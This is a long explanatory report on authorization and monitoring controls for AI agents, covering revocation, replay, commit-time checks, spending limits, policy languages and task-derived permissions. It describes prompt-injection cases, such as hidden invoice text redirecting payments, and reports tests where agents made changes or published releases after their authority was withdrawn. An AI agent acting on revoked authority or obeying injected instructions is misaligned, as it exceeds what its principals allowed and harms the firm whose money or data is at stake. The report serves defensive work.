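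In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs where only the task was cancelled, and in one where the authority was retired but no fence was installed. The fence blocked the action in both runs that had one. These results show that the firm needs a check at the gateway, after the queue, though a few scripted runs can't show how often such actions go through. Even a fence can't recall information that a recipient already has, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

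### Single-use grants and replay

In a *replay*, someone reuses a valid grant. The usual defence is to put a single-use random number, called a *nonce*, in the grant and have the service record it when it accepts the grant. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives the example of an approval that expires after 15 minutes and contains a nonce and a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact action. Changing the amount changes the digest, and a second attempt with the same nonce fails.

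However, an agent can repeat a payment without reusing a token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. Because the first token is spent, the issuer provides a new one, and $1,000 leaves the account even though the agent used each token only once.

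In a test of 10,152 runs across three model families, agents proposed an equivalent action again after an uncertain outcome in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout. Every run had an uncertain outcome by design, so these figures don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary work. A firm with 400 invoices a month should still expect some lost acknowledgements.

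The solution is to count uses against the person's decision instead of against the token. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, would handle the invoice like this:

1. The issuer records the exact payment, the finance manager's confirmation and the number of uses allowed, here one. Any later request based on the same confirmation gets the same record.
2. Before the payment, the program that will send it marks the use as "prepared". The ledger lets only one program do this.
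3. The program sends the payment with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at this payment.
4. If no reply comes, it tries again with the same key. A bank that supports such keys returns the earlier result instead of paying again.
5. When the receipt arrives, the program marks the use as "committed".

Withdrawals go through the same ledger, so if the finance manager cancels before step 2, the payment can't start. In the tests, CapLease and an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records both prevented every duplicate, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not from a special token. If the bank ignores the key, the ledger can still limit the firm to one authorized attempt, but it can't guarantee a single payment after a crash.

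The ledger must also detect when two requests are for the same payment, even if the agent gives supplier S's name in one and its account number in the other. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%. The record must include the invoice number, because S may send two genuine invoices for €1,840 and treating them as one would block a legitimate payment. These checks don't prevent different payments from together exceeding a budget, which requires a limit on concurrent spending.

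### The gap between check and use

An unexpired and unused grant can still rest on facts that have changed. The agent may verify S's account number on Tuesday and pay on Thursday, after S has moved to another bank. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in language-model agents, using 66 tasks. When they rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and fused separate tools all at once, the rate of the vulnerability in executed runs fell only from 12% to 8%. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

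In tests, checking authorization again outside the model at the moment of action stopped far more outdated actions than relying on an earlier approval. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports scripted tests in which authority had expired, changed or been revoked. A system that relied on the earlier approval rejected none of 112 outdated operations, while one that checked again at each sensitive step rejected all of them and let all 32 legitimate recoveries succeed. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports a larger test in which an advance check let through all 4,403 actions that had become invalid. A second check, which compared both the action and the state of its authorization, blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

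Such clean results are unsurprising when a system either rechecks nothing or rechecks everything the test changes. It is harder to determine what the final check must cover.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*. At the moment of commit, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. A justification has five parts:

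| Part | What it must establish | Invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody entitled to approve this action has done so, and the approval is still live | The finance manager's approval stands |
| Premises | The outside facts behind the approval have not changed | S's account and the amount due are as she saw them |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has confirmed delivery |
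| Binding | The action about to take effect is the approved one | Same payee, amount and reference |
| Eligibility | The route to execution is still open | Nobody has cancelled this payment run |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

These facts often belong to different departments or services, and a natural way to check them is to ask for some current evidence of each. Santos-Grueiro shows why this fails with an example about a support ticket. For the invoice, suppose that each approval permits a payment of €1,840 "to S's account on file":

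1. The finance manager gives approval 3 when S's record is at version 7.
2. Somebody changes the account number, and the record moves to version 8.
3. A second manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then withdraws it because she can't verify the new account.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

A decision point that checks the grant and the premise separately will permit the payment, because approval 3's grant is still live and approval 4's premise matches the current record. But neither approval is valid for this payment. Approval 3 rests on an outdated premise, and the finance manager who gave it never saw the new account. The only person who did see that account has withdrawn her approval, approval 4.

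The mistake lies in the order of two quantifiers. With $J$ for a justification and $s$ for one of its parts, the correct rule and the faulty one are:

$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ J_s \text{ holds} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \forall s\ \exists J:\ J_s \text{ holds}$$

Enforcing the correct rule requires that each piece of evidence be labeled with the justification it belongs to, and that the decision point reject any mix of evidence from different justifications. One valid justification is enough, so if a third manager verifies the account and approves version 8, the payment can proceed despite the two failed approvals.

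CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, authenticates the evidence and selects a complete justification. The manager could withdraw her approval just after that, so the service that makes the change has to check again in the same indivisible step as the change. Computer-checked proofs show that, in a model of this design, every committed action had a complete, valid justification when it was committed. They also show that checking the parts separately can permit an action that no live approval covers at the current version.

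The proofs hold only if the approval service and the owners of the other facts issue honest evidence and never reuse an identifier. The policy must also list every fact that matters, every protected change must go through the checking service, and that service must be sound. The proofs still hold if the agent, its prompts and the text it reads are all hostile. They apply to the model and do not show that the Python code matches it.

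#### Failures in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In one of these, the user approved a command without seeing some of its arguments, and in another the approved command ran on a different machine. In the other five advisories, the approval remained in force after something changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it.

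In the 12 cases, nothing had changed and the product needed a better binding, which suggests that rechecking for changes would leave many failures in place. The sample can't show how common either kind of failure is, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro did the classification. None of the advisories involves a mixture of two approvals, which appears only in constructed tests.

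#### What agents do when authority changes

In the service study, five models worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the facts. The agent received no signal, a notice, or access to a tool for checking the status. These are the runs in which it finished the task with an unauthorized change, when nothing outside the agent blocked it:

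| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's interface blocked many of its requests as possible cyber misuse. The first column partly reflects the test's design, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not discover the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorized. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT still made an unauthorized change in eight and Sonnet in nine.

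The second column shows that the stronger models obey a withdrawal when they are notified of it, but the notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT much more than Sonnet. GPT used it after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet used it in 12.

The same thing can happen when a person approves each action. In LangChain's approval feature, a reviewer accepts a pending call and the software then executes it without checking whether the approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts or withdrew the approval between acceptance and execution, and all 28 writes still went through. The model had no turn during that interval, so better judgement by the model would not have stopped them.

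In the coding tasks, agents fixed a bug and then published the result, but the release owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. All 12 attempts by GPT, Fable and Sonnet to publish there succeeded without a grant check, and none succeeded with one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agents then published to a staging area, which the instructions named as the fallback and for which they had separate permission. The code passed its tests in all 12 unauthorized releases, so a test of the finished code would have rated them as successes. The official scorer for τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, also gave full marks to runs in which the agent changed an account after losing permission.

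Protected systems showed zero unauthorized changes because of how the tests were set up. In the service study, the protected service and the program that labelled the results applied the same rule, so no unauthorized change could appear. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In that study, 42 of the protected runs offered a legitimate way to continue, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT found it in 30 of them and Sonnet in 16.

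#### Which facts to include

A firm that ties approvals to too many facts will refuse good payments. In the LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated it. All five models also sent two approved changes together at least once. The first change gave the ticket a new version, so the second was refused even though a person had approved both. A new account number should stop the payment of invoice 4471, but a new telephone number for S should not.

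Leaving facts out can let invalid actions through. On a broad suite of 2,560 attacks, Shu's reimplementation of commit-time authorization let through 44.5% of the invalid actions, compared with 25% for Shu's system and none for CONTINUITY, the system for which others had designed the suite. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final service, and that the suite tests additional requirements, such as where data came from. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that a firm cannot buy this protection ready-made, because the result depends on whether somebody has listed the right facts.

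### When approval and resource belong to different services

A single database can check an approval and make a change in one indivisible step. But the firm's approvals are in its own system and the money is at the bank. If the bank checks the approval and then pays, the finance manager can withdraw her approval between the check and the payment. Checking again before paying shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

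Santos-Grueiro bridges it with a *reservation*, a short-lived grant for one exact action:

1. The approval system checks the complete justification for paying invoice 4471.
2. It issues a signed reservation with the exact payment, an expiry time, a nonce and the version of the record that the payment will change.
3. The bank checks the reservation and its own record.
4. In one step, the bank makes the payment and marks the nonce as used.

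The reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it has ended. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the correct time, the bank may act on it up to $\tau + 2\epsilon$ seconds after the approval system issued it. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the bank could still pay up to eleven seconds after the approval is withdrawn. A change in the firm's ledger, such as a new credit note, could also come too late to stop the payment. Short-lived tokens involve the same trade-off, but here the risk covers one known payment for a few seconds instead of everything the agent may do for an hour.

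Very short reservations can expire before anyone uses them. With sixteen workers sharing one client program, almost none of the reservations that lasted 100 milliseconds led to a completed action, because the program took about 342 milliseconds to pass them on. When each worker had its own process and changed a different record, over 95% succeeded. When all sixteen tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because its change made the other reservations out of date. CommitGate's checks added less than a millisecond on average to a path that took roughly 50 milliseconds. The tests did not cover long outages, and they covered withdrawals while a reservation was active only in a simulation with artificial clock ticks.

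If even a few seconds is too long, the firm and the bank need either reservations that the firm can revoke or a commit that both systems complete together. Both options make the bank depend on the firm's approval system, so an outage there can delay a payment that everyone still wants to make.

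## Limits that apply across many actions

A reservation covers a single action, but a series of actions can do harm even when the grant permits each one. Suppose the accounts agent may pay existing suppliers up to €5,000 at a time. An attacker takes over supplier S's mailbox and sends ten plausible invoices for €4,900 each. Every payment is within the grant, so if nothing checks the invoices against deliveries, the agent pays them all and the firm loses €49,000 in a day.

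Actions that are each permitted can also combine to leak information. An agent may have good reasons to read the payroll file and to email suppliers, but if it does both, it can send salary data to a supplier. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They tested a gateway that hid email addresses from an agent but still let it filter records by the hidden field and see how many matched. The agent got two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Together, the counts suggested whose addresses they were, even though no reply contained an address.

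To prevent such results, the decision point needs a record $H$ of what has already happened:

$$\text{decision} = f(\text{identity}, k, r, x, p, G, H)$$

| Limit | Rule for the accounts agent | What the decision point must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Pay at most €10,000 a week | The amount of each payment |
| Rate | Make at most 20 payments an hour | The time of each payment |
| Order | Pay only after the warehouse confirms delivery | Which steps have finished |
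| Forbidden combination | Send nothing outside the firm after reading the payroll file | What the agent has read |

The firm must also choose whose actions count towards a limit. Three agents with separate limits of €10,000 can spend €30,000 between them. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers rules for agents' tool calls that depend on earlier activity, but it keeps a separate history for each session. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count, so an agent that can open sessions could reset its own limit. Counting spending against the payment account is safer, because every payment leaves from there, whichever agent or session requested it.

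If a weekly limit of €10,000 resets on Monday, the agent can spend €10,000 on Sunday and another €10,000 the next morning. A rolling limit prevents this by counting all spending in the seven days before each request. AWS's rules can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so the firm would have to keep a weekly total elsewhere.

A rule that requires one step before another may let a single earlier step authorize several later ones. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour. As written, the rule checks only that the approval occurred, so a second identical sale within the hour would also pass. A firm that wants one sale per approval has to add a count to the rule.

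### Combinations an agent may not hold together

David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised a well-known rule of this kind in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). A consultant who has seen one bank's secrets must not see those of a competing bank. Brewer and Nash sort information by company and put competing companies in the same conflict class. At first the consultant may open any company's file. After opening Bank A's, the consultant can no longer open Bank B's, but can still open an oil company's. If $K(c)$ is the class of company $c$, and $H_r$ contains the companies whose files the consultant has read, then:

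$$\text{may read } c \iff \forall c' \in H_r:\ c' = c \ \lor\ K(c') \neq K(c)$$

An ordinary access matrix can't express this, because neither bank's file is off limits until the consultant has opened the other.

Suppose the accounts agent negotiates prices with competing suppliers S and T. Once a run has opened S's confidential price list, the decision point keeps that run out of T's file, so the agent can't quote S's prices to T. But the run could copy S's prices into the landlord's folder, where a second run that deals with T might read them. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar an agent from writing to one company's file if it can read another company's confidential information.

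These rules severely restrict consultants, who can't forget what they know about a client. A firm can start a fresh run of an agent, but this helps only if the new run won't read notes left by the earlier one.

The payroll rule works in a similar way. Millstone and colleagues cite the developer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak data while doing exactly what its task requires. A rule that tracks the agent's earlier actions can allow any two and refuse the third.

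### Two payments at the same time

Suppose the weekly limit is €10,000, the firm has already spent €8,700, and the agent sends two requests for €1,000 at almost the same moment. If the decision point only compares each request with the ledger, both pass:

| Step | Checking the ledger only | Reserving the amount first |
|---|---|---|
| Request A arrives | €8,700 + €1,000 = €9,700, so permit | €9,700, so permit and reserve €1,000 |
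| Request B arrives | The ledger still shows €8,700, so permit | €8,700 + €1,000 reserved + €1,000 = €10,700, so deny |
| The bank executes | It pays both, and the total is €10,700 | It pays A, and the total is €9,700 |

With $C$ for the amount already spent, $R$ for the amount reserved, $x$ for the new payment and $L$ for the limit, the rule is:

$$\text{permit} \iff C + R + x \le L$$

The decision point must test this and add $x$ to $R$ in one indivisible step. Otherwise both requests could read the old value of $R$ before either changes it. When the bank confirms a payment, the amount moves from $R$ to $C$. When the payment definitely fails, the decision point releases the amount. If nobody knows whether the bank paid, the amount should stay reserved until somebody finds out.

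Agents often make several calls in parallel, and together these can exceed a limit that each would meet alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS in Dogwood, its language for history-based rules. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Counting requests is safer, but a transfer that the bank rejects would still use up part of the cap. The firm can restore that part as soon as it knows the transfer has failed.

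### When rules conflict or data is missing

A firm soon has many rules, written by different people, and some will conflict over the same payment. In XACML, a policy standard from the industry consortium OASIS, each rule gives one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable, or indeterminate, which means the engine couldn't evaluate the rule. The firm chooses a *combining algorithm* to turn these results into one decision.

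Suppose one rule permits payments to existing suppliers and a second denies payments to suppliers on hold. If an existing supplier is on hold, "deny-overrides" blocks the payment, "permit-overrides" allows it, and "first-applicable" follows whichever rule comes first. If the hold record is missing and the second rule marks it as required, "deny-overrides" gives an indeterminate result. An enforcement point that allows payments only on a clear permit will then refuse the payment.

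Cedar, a newer language that AWS developed, makes these choices for the firm. It denies any request that no rule permits, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. A short policy for the accounts agent could be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource == Account::"payments"
) when {
  context.payeeStatus == "existing" &&
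  context.amountCents <= 500000
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.payeeOnHold };
```

The agent may transfer up to €5,000 to an existing supplier, unless the supplier is on hold. Missing data is more dangerous here than in the XACML example, because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the gateway leaves out "payeeStatus", Cedar skips the permit and denies the payment, but if it leaves out "payeeOnHold", Cedar skips the forbid and allows the payment, even if S is on hold. To prevent this, the firm can have the software reject requests that lack the field, or rewrite the forbid so that it applies unless the request shows there is no hold.

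Millstone and colleagues built their gateway on Cedar and added a third outcome, "defer", which holds a call until somebody outside the agent decides. The strictest result applies. They also separate the data owner's rules from the rules for a particular agent. Only the data owner's rules can permit a call, and the agent's rules can only narrow that permission. A team that configures its own agent therefore can't grant it access that the owner withheld.

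Tests of the gateway used four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for business records. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. When the agents had only a prompt listing the data-handling rules, 57.6% of trials failed. Adding the gateway reduced this to 0.2%. Compared with giving agents no such rules, the prompt alone reduced the share of final answers containing exact protected values from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the agents fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%.

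The gateway also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some tasks required actions that the policy forbade. The share completed safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The gateway was supposed to intervene in most of the tasks, so the results don't show how much it would hinder ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, designed limits on totals but did not test them.

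### What automated analysis can prove

Plain Cedar rules don't keep track of earlier requests, so the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules and data. An analysis tool can therefore translate the rules into logical formulas and check every possible request at once, not just a sample. For the firm's policy, it could prove that no combination of rules permits a payment to a new payee. After an edit, it could also look for a request that the new version permits and the old one denied. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts ordinary language into Cedar rules, and these checks would help users who can't read the result. If the conversion turned €5,000 into €50,000, the tool could show that the rules permit a €6,000 payment, which the manager never meant to allow.

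Such a proof covers only the rules as written, so it can't show that €5,000 is a sensible ceiling or that the supplier file is correct. It also doesn't cover Dogwood's history conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language partly because those conditions rule out Cedar's automated analysis.

A firm can keep some of the benefit by writing its history limits only as forbid rules. Suppose the tool has proved that the plain Cedar rules never permit a payment to a new payee. Adding a forbid rule for the weekly total can only remove permissions, so the proof still holds, whereas adding a history-based permit rule could invalidate it.

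### What a monitor can enforce by stopping actions

Fred Schneider worked out the limits of enforcement by refusal in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would violate the policy. A monitor of this kind knows only what has happened so far, so it can enforce only policies whose every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterwards. Computer scientists call these *safety properties*. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, then:

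$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Any run that breaks the policy has a beginning that no continuation $\tau$ can fix. The weekly limit fits this definition because the agent can't later undo having spent €10,700. Rules that require actions to happen in a certain order or forbid certain combinations of actions also fit.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Invoice 4471 must eventually be paid" by halting the agent. However long the invoice stays unpaid, the agent could still pay it later, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Halting the agent would also prevent it from ever paying the invoice.

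Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but a monitor that can only refuse calls still can't prevent it. "Paid by Friday at 17:00" is a safety property, since anyone can tell at 17:01 whether the agent has broken it. To prevent the violation, something has to make the payment or warn a person in time. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor able to insert actions can enforce more policies than one that only halts a program. For the invoice, such a monitor would itself need permission to pay. According to InfoQ, AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, and refusing calls won't be enough to enforce them.

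Schneider's result also implies that a monitor cannot enforce many secrecy policies. Whether the row counts leaked an address depends on what the agent would have seen if the address had been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, but a monitor observes only one. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing every filter on a hidden field. Millstone and colleagues point out that such a ban would also disable legitimate rules that select records by that field.

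### Limits already in use for payments

With UK variable recurring payments, the bank enforces the consent's limits on each payment and on the total for each period. A consent for supplier S might allow £2,000 per payment and £10,000 per week. Under Open Banking's specification, the consent also sets whether periods start from the date of the consent or follow the calendar. The bank both tracks the total and executes the payments, so it can check the limits, reserve the amount and pay within its own systems.

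However, the limit applies to each consent separately. If the firm gives ten suppliers consents of £10,000 a week each, the agent can spend £100,000 a week, so the firm still needs its own overall limit.

AP2, the protocol for shopping agents, records the user's constraints in signed mandates. A mandate's price range limits each purchase but not the total. If a user approves up to €100 at any of three shops, the agent might spend €100 at each. A shop can verify the signature and the price, but it can't see what the agent bought elsewhere. To enforce a total, somebody who sees all the purchases, such as the card issuer, has to add them up.

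### AADP and TraceGrant

Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes a standard way to reserve budgets for agents' actions. It is an individual IETF draft from August 2026, with no endorsement. An invoice payment would go like this:

1. The enforcement point sends the exact payment to the decision point, with a unique identifier.
2. The decision point checks whether anybody has engaged the emergency stop, then checks the rules and budgets.
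3. If the payment passes, the decision point reserves the amount from every budget involved, makes a lasting record and returns a permit, preferably with a deadline.
4. The enforcement point makes the payment and reports the outcome.
5. If no report arrives by the deadline, the decision point cancels the permit and releases the reserved amount.

The decision point must reserve from all the budgets or from none. If the weekly budget has room for the payment but supplier S's monthly budget doesn't, reserving from the weekly budget would tie up money for a payment that can't happen.

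Releasing unreported amounts prevents an agent from using up the week's budget by requesting permits and never paying, but it can also let spending exceed that budget. Suppose the enforcement point pays €1,000 and crashes before it can report. At the deadline, the decision point releases the €1,000, its record goes back to €8,700, and it permits another payment of €1,000. The real total is then €10,700, the same as in the race between two requests. Checking with the bank before releasing the money would prevent this, although the amount might stay reserved for longer.

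Saha's abstract also states that an agent must never execute an irreversible action on its own. Saha warns against treating an action as reversible when undoing it depends on an outside party, as a refund from S would. Read strictly, this would require a person to approve most supplier payments. The detailed rule is narrower. It explicitly covers only the tier of actions that run automatically without a budget, so it is unclear how the rule applies to payments within a budget.

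Saha reports no tests against attacks. The reference software handled roughly 1,940 to 2,840 decisions and reports per second on one machine, so it should be fast enough for a firm with a few thousand payments a month.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the order and number of actions within one task. Before the agent reads any outside material, TraceGrant turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the permitted actions and how often the agent may take each one, the required steps and their order, and the evidence needed to show each step is complete. For invoice 4471, it might require the agent to read the invoice, confirm delivery and pay once. Each call must advance a step whose prerequisites are complete, and it receives a certificate that works only once.

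TraceGrant also verifies every required step before it accepts the agent's claim to have finished. It can't make the agent pay an invoice, but it can reject a report of success while the invoice is unpaid. A monitor can enforce this rule because it is a safety property.

In the most direct test of these limits, Liao and colleagues submitted 82 improper calls straight to TraceGrant's runtime checks, including out-of-order and repeated calls, and TraceGrant refused them all. With the checks switched off, TraceGrant refused 11.8% of the out-of-order calls and none of the repeated ones.

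With TraceGrant, no attack succeeded in 949 cases from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, compared with 9.64% without a defence. None succeeded in 400 cases from Agent Security Bench either, compared with 85% without a defence. The second result is less impressive because TraceGrant recorded the available tools before the benchmark added the attacker's tools, so those could never enter a contract. On AgentDojo without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 85.28% to 80.71% with TraceGrant. AgentDojo runs also took about a third longer on average.

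Attackers who knew the design succeeded in two of 100 further cases. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number and amount. The agent took the right steps in the right order and made only one payment, but the money went to the attacker. In the other, the attacker redirected a rent payment because the contract left out an optional field for the recipient. Counting payments would not have stopped either attack, but comparing the account with a trusted supplier file could have.

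Liao and colleagues leave concurrent actions to future work. Two agents could each hold a valid contract to pay €1,000 when the firm has only €1,300 left for the week, and neither contract would show that limit. The firm would also need a shared budget that neither agent can raise and that reserves money before each payment.

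## Deriving permissions from the task

A weekly limit caps what the firm can lose, but the decision point still can't use it to determine which payments the finance manager asked for. A grant that fits one task would settle that, but a firm with 400 invoices a month can't write 400 grants by hand. The finance manager has already described the task, though, when she told the agent to pay invoice 4471. TraceGrant turns such a request into a contract, and several other systems also derive permissions from it. They work in roughly this order:

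1. The user states the task.
2. Software translates the request into permissions, before the agent reads any invoice, email or web page.
3. The agent chooses its calls, perhaps under the influence of text that an attacker planted.
4. A fixed program compares each call with the permissions.

The order matters because a language model usually translates the task into permissions. If that model read the PDF of invoice 4471 first, hidden text could make it put the attacker's account number into the permissions. The program in step 4 only compares values, so hidden instructions don't affect it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same precaution to coding agents. Its system limits authority for the whole task before the repository's text is available, and sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit.

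Permissions are hard to derive from a request because requests leave out details the agent needs. "Pay invoice 4471" contains neither an amount nor an account number, and the agent may find both in material that an attacker can edit. A system that refuses every value missing from the request will block much useful work, but accepting whatever the agent finds gives no protection against such edits.

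### Progent and CaMeL

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express permissions as rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then checks whether a proposed change would permit any new call. If $P$ is the set of calls now permitted and $P'$ is the proposed set:

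$$P' \subseteq P:\ \text{apply automatically} \qquad\qquad P' \not\subseteq P:\ \text{require approval}$$

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail and post messages. This needs approval because it adds permissions. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to allow messages only to that name, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver detects the added permission and the approver can refuse it.

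The solver can detect that permissions have grown, but it cannot determine whether the user would want them to. The to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrived by email, and both required new permissions. Progent leaves the decision to either a person or a setting that accepts or denies every expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its rules, which could still happen if the setting accepts every expansion. A person would have few requests to review, since only 6% of updates needed approval in tests on AgentDojo.

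Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works through 97 ordinary tasks with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. In the attacked versions, some of the data the tools return contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark then checks the simulated accounts and files to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

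CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the planning. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A restricted interpreter runs the program, and a second, quarantined model turns untrusted text into structured values such as an amount or a date. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. A manipulated invoice can therefore supply a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

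This separation slows agents and reduces the number of tasks they complete. When Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks that the model Qwen3-max completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and runs took about thirteen times as long. Li and colleagues built a competing system and adapted CaMeL to their own test set-up, so a version tuned by CaMeL's designers might do better.

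Least privilege also assumes that a task has one smallest set of permissions, but some tasks have several. To find out whether invoice 4471 is already paid, the agent could read the firm's ledger or the bank's payment history. Either is enough, and neither permission contains the other. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), a system called MiniScope orders OAuth scopes by which ones contain others, then uses a cost model to settle the remaining choices. The result depends on the assigned costs. Zhu and colleagues, who designed MiniScope, do not discuss whether several sets could tie for the lowest cost.

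### PAuth

Progent and CaMeL run on the agent's side, where a bank can't verify them. PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose as their alternative to ever finer OAuth scopes, puts the check in the services instead. For the payment of a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, it works like this:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and software passes the text to Citi and Chase.
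2. Each company's language model translates the text into simple code. It sees the task and the list of available tools, but no outside data.
3. A fixed program reduces Chase's code to a *slice*, a formula for the call that Chase should expect: `Chase.transfer(user, citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)`.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an *envelope*, which names the call that produced the value and carries Citi's signature.
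5. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the call.

A $100 payment to Citi passes, but a $101 payment to Citi or a $100 payment to anyone else fails. After a failure, Chase asks the user to approve that exact payment rather than grant a general permission to transfer money.

The envelope gives Chase a balance it couldn't otherwise verify, but it reduces the user's privacy because every service involved sees the text of the task. Slices can also restrict a payment to a payee whom the user never identified by account number. In another example, a user wants to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The slice requires the payee to be the sender of an incoming payment of 10.00 in the bank's own signed records, so the agent can't choose where the money goes.

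Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built by adapting AgentDojo's tasks and adding five shopping tasks. AuthBench has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 improper calls. An improper call might change the payee, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls.

PAuth accepted all 100 tasks after the researchers had reworded the vague ones. With AgentDojo's original wording, it accepted 71 and asked the user about the other 29. One of the original tasks told the agent to add a colleague to the "necessary channels" without naming them. In this paper, "blocked" also means that the service asks the user, so an attack fails only if the user then refuses. Most testers in Anthropic's study did not refuse. PAuth's questions should be rarer and more specific, which may help, but AuthBench did not measure how people answer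 them.

If the slices are right, the 634 refusals are almost guaranteed, because an exact comparison will reject a changed account number. The language model's translation is the part that could go wrong. GPT-4.1 did most of the translating, and two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes would mostly be harmless, because a wrong slice is very unlikely to match an attacker's payee and amount by accident.

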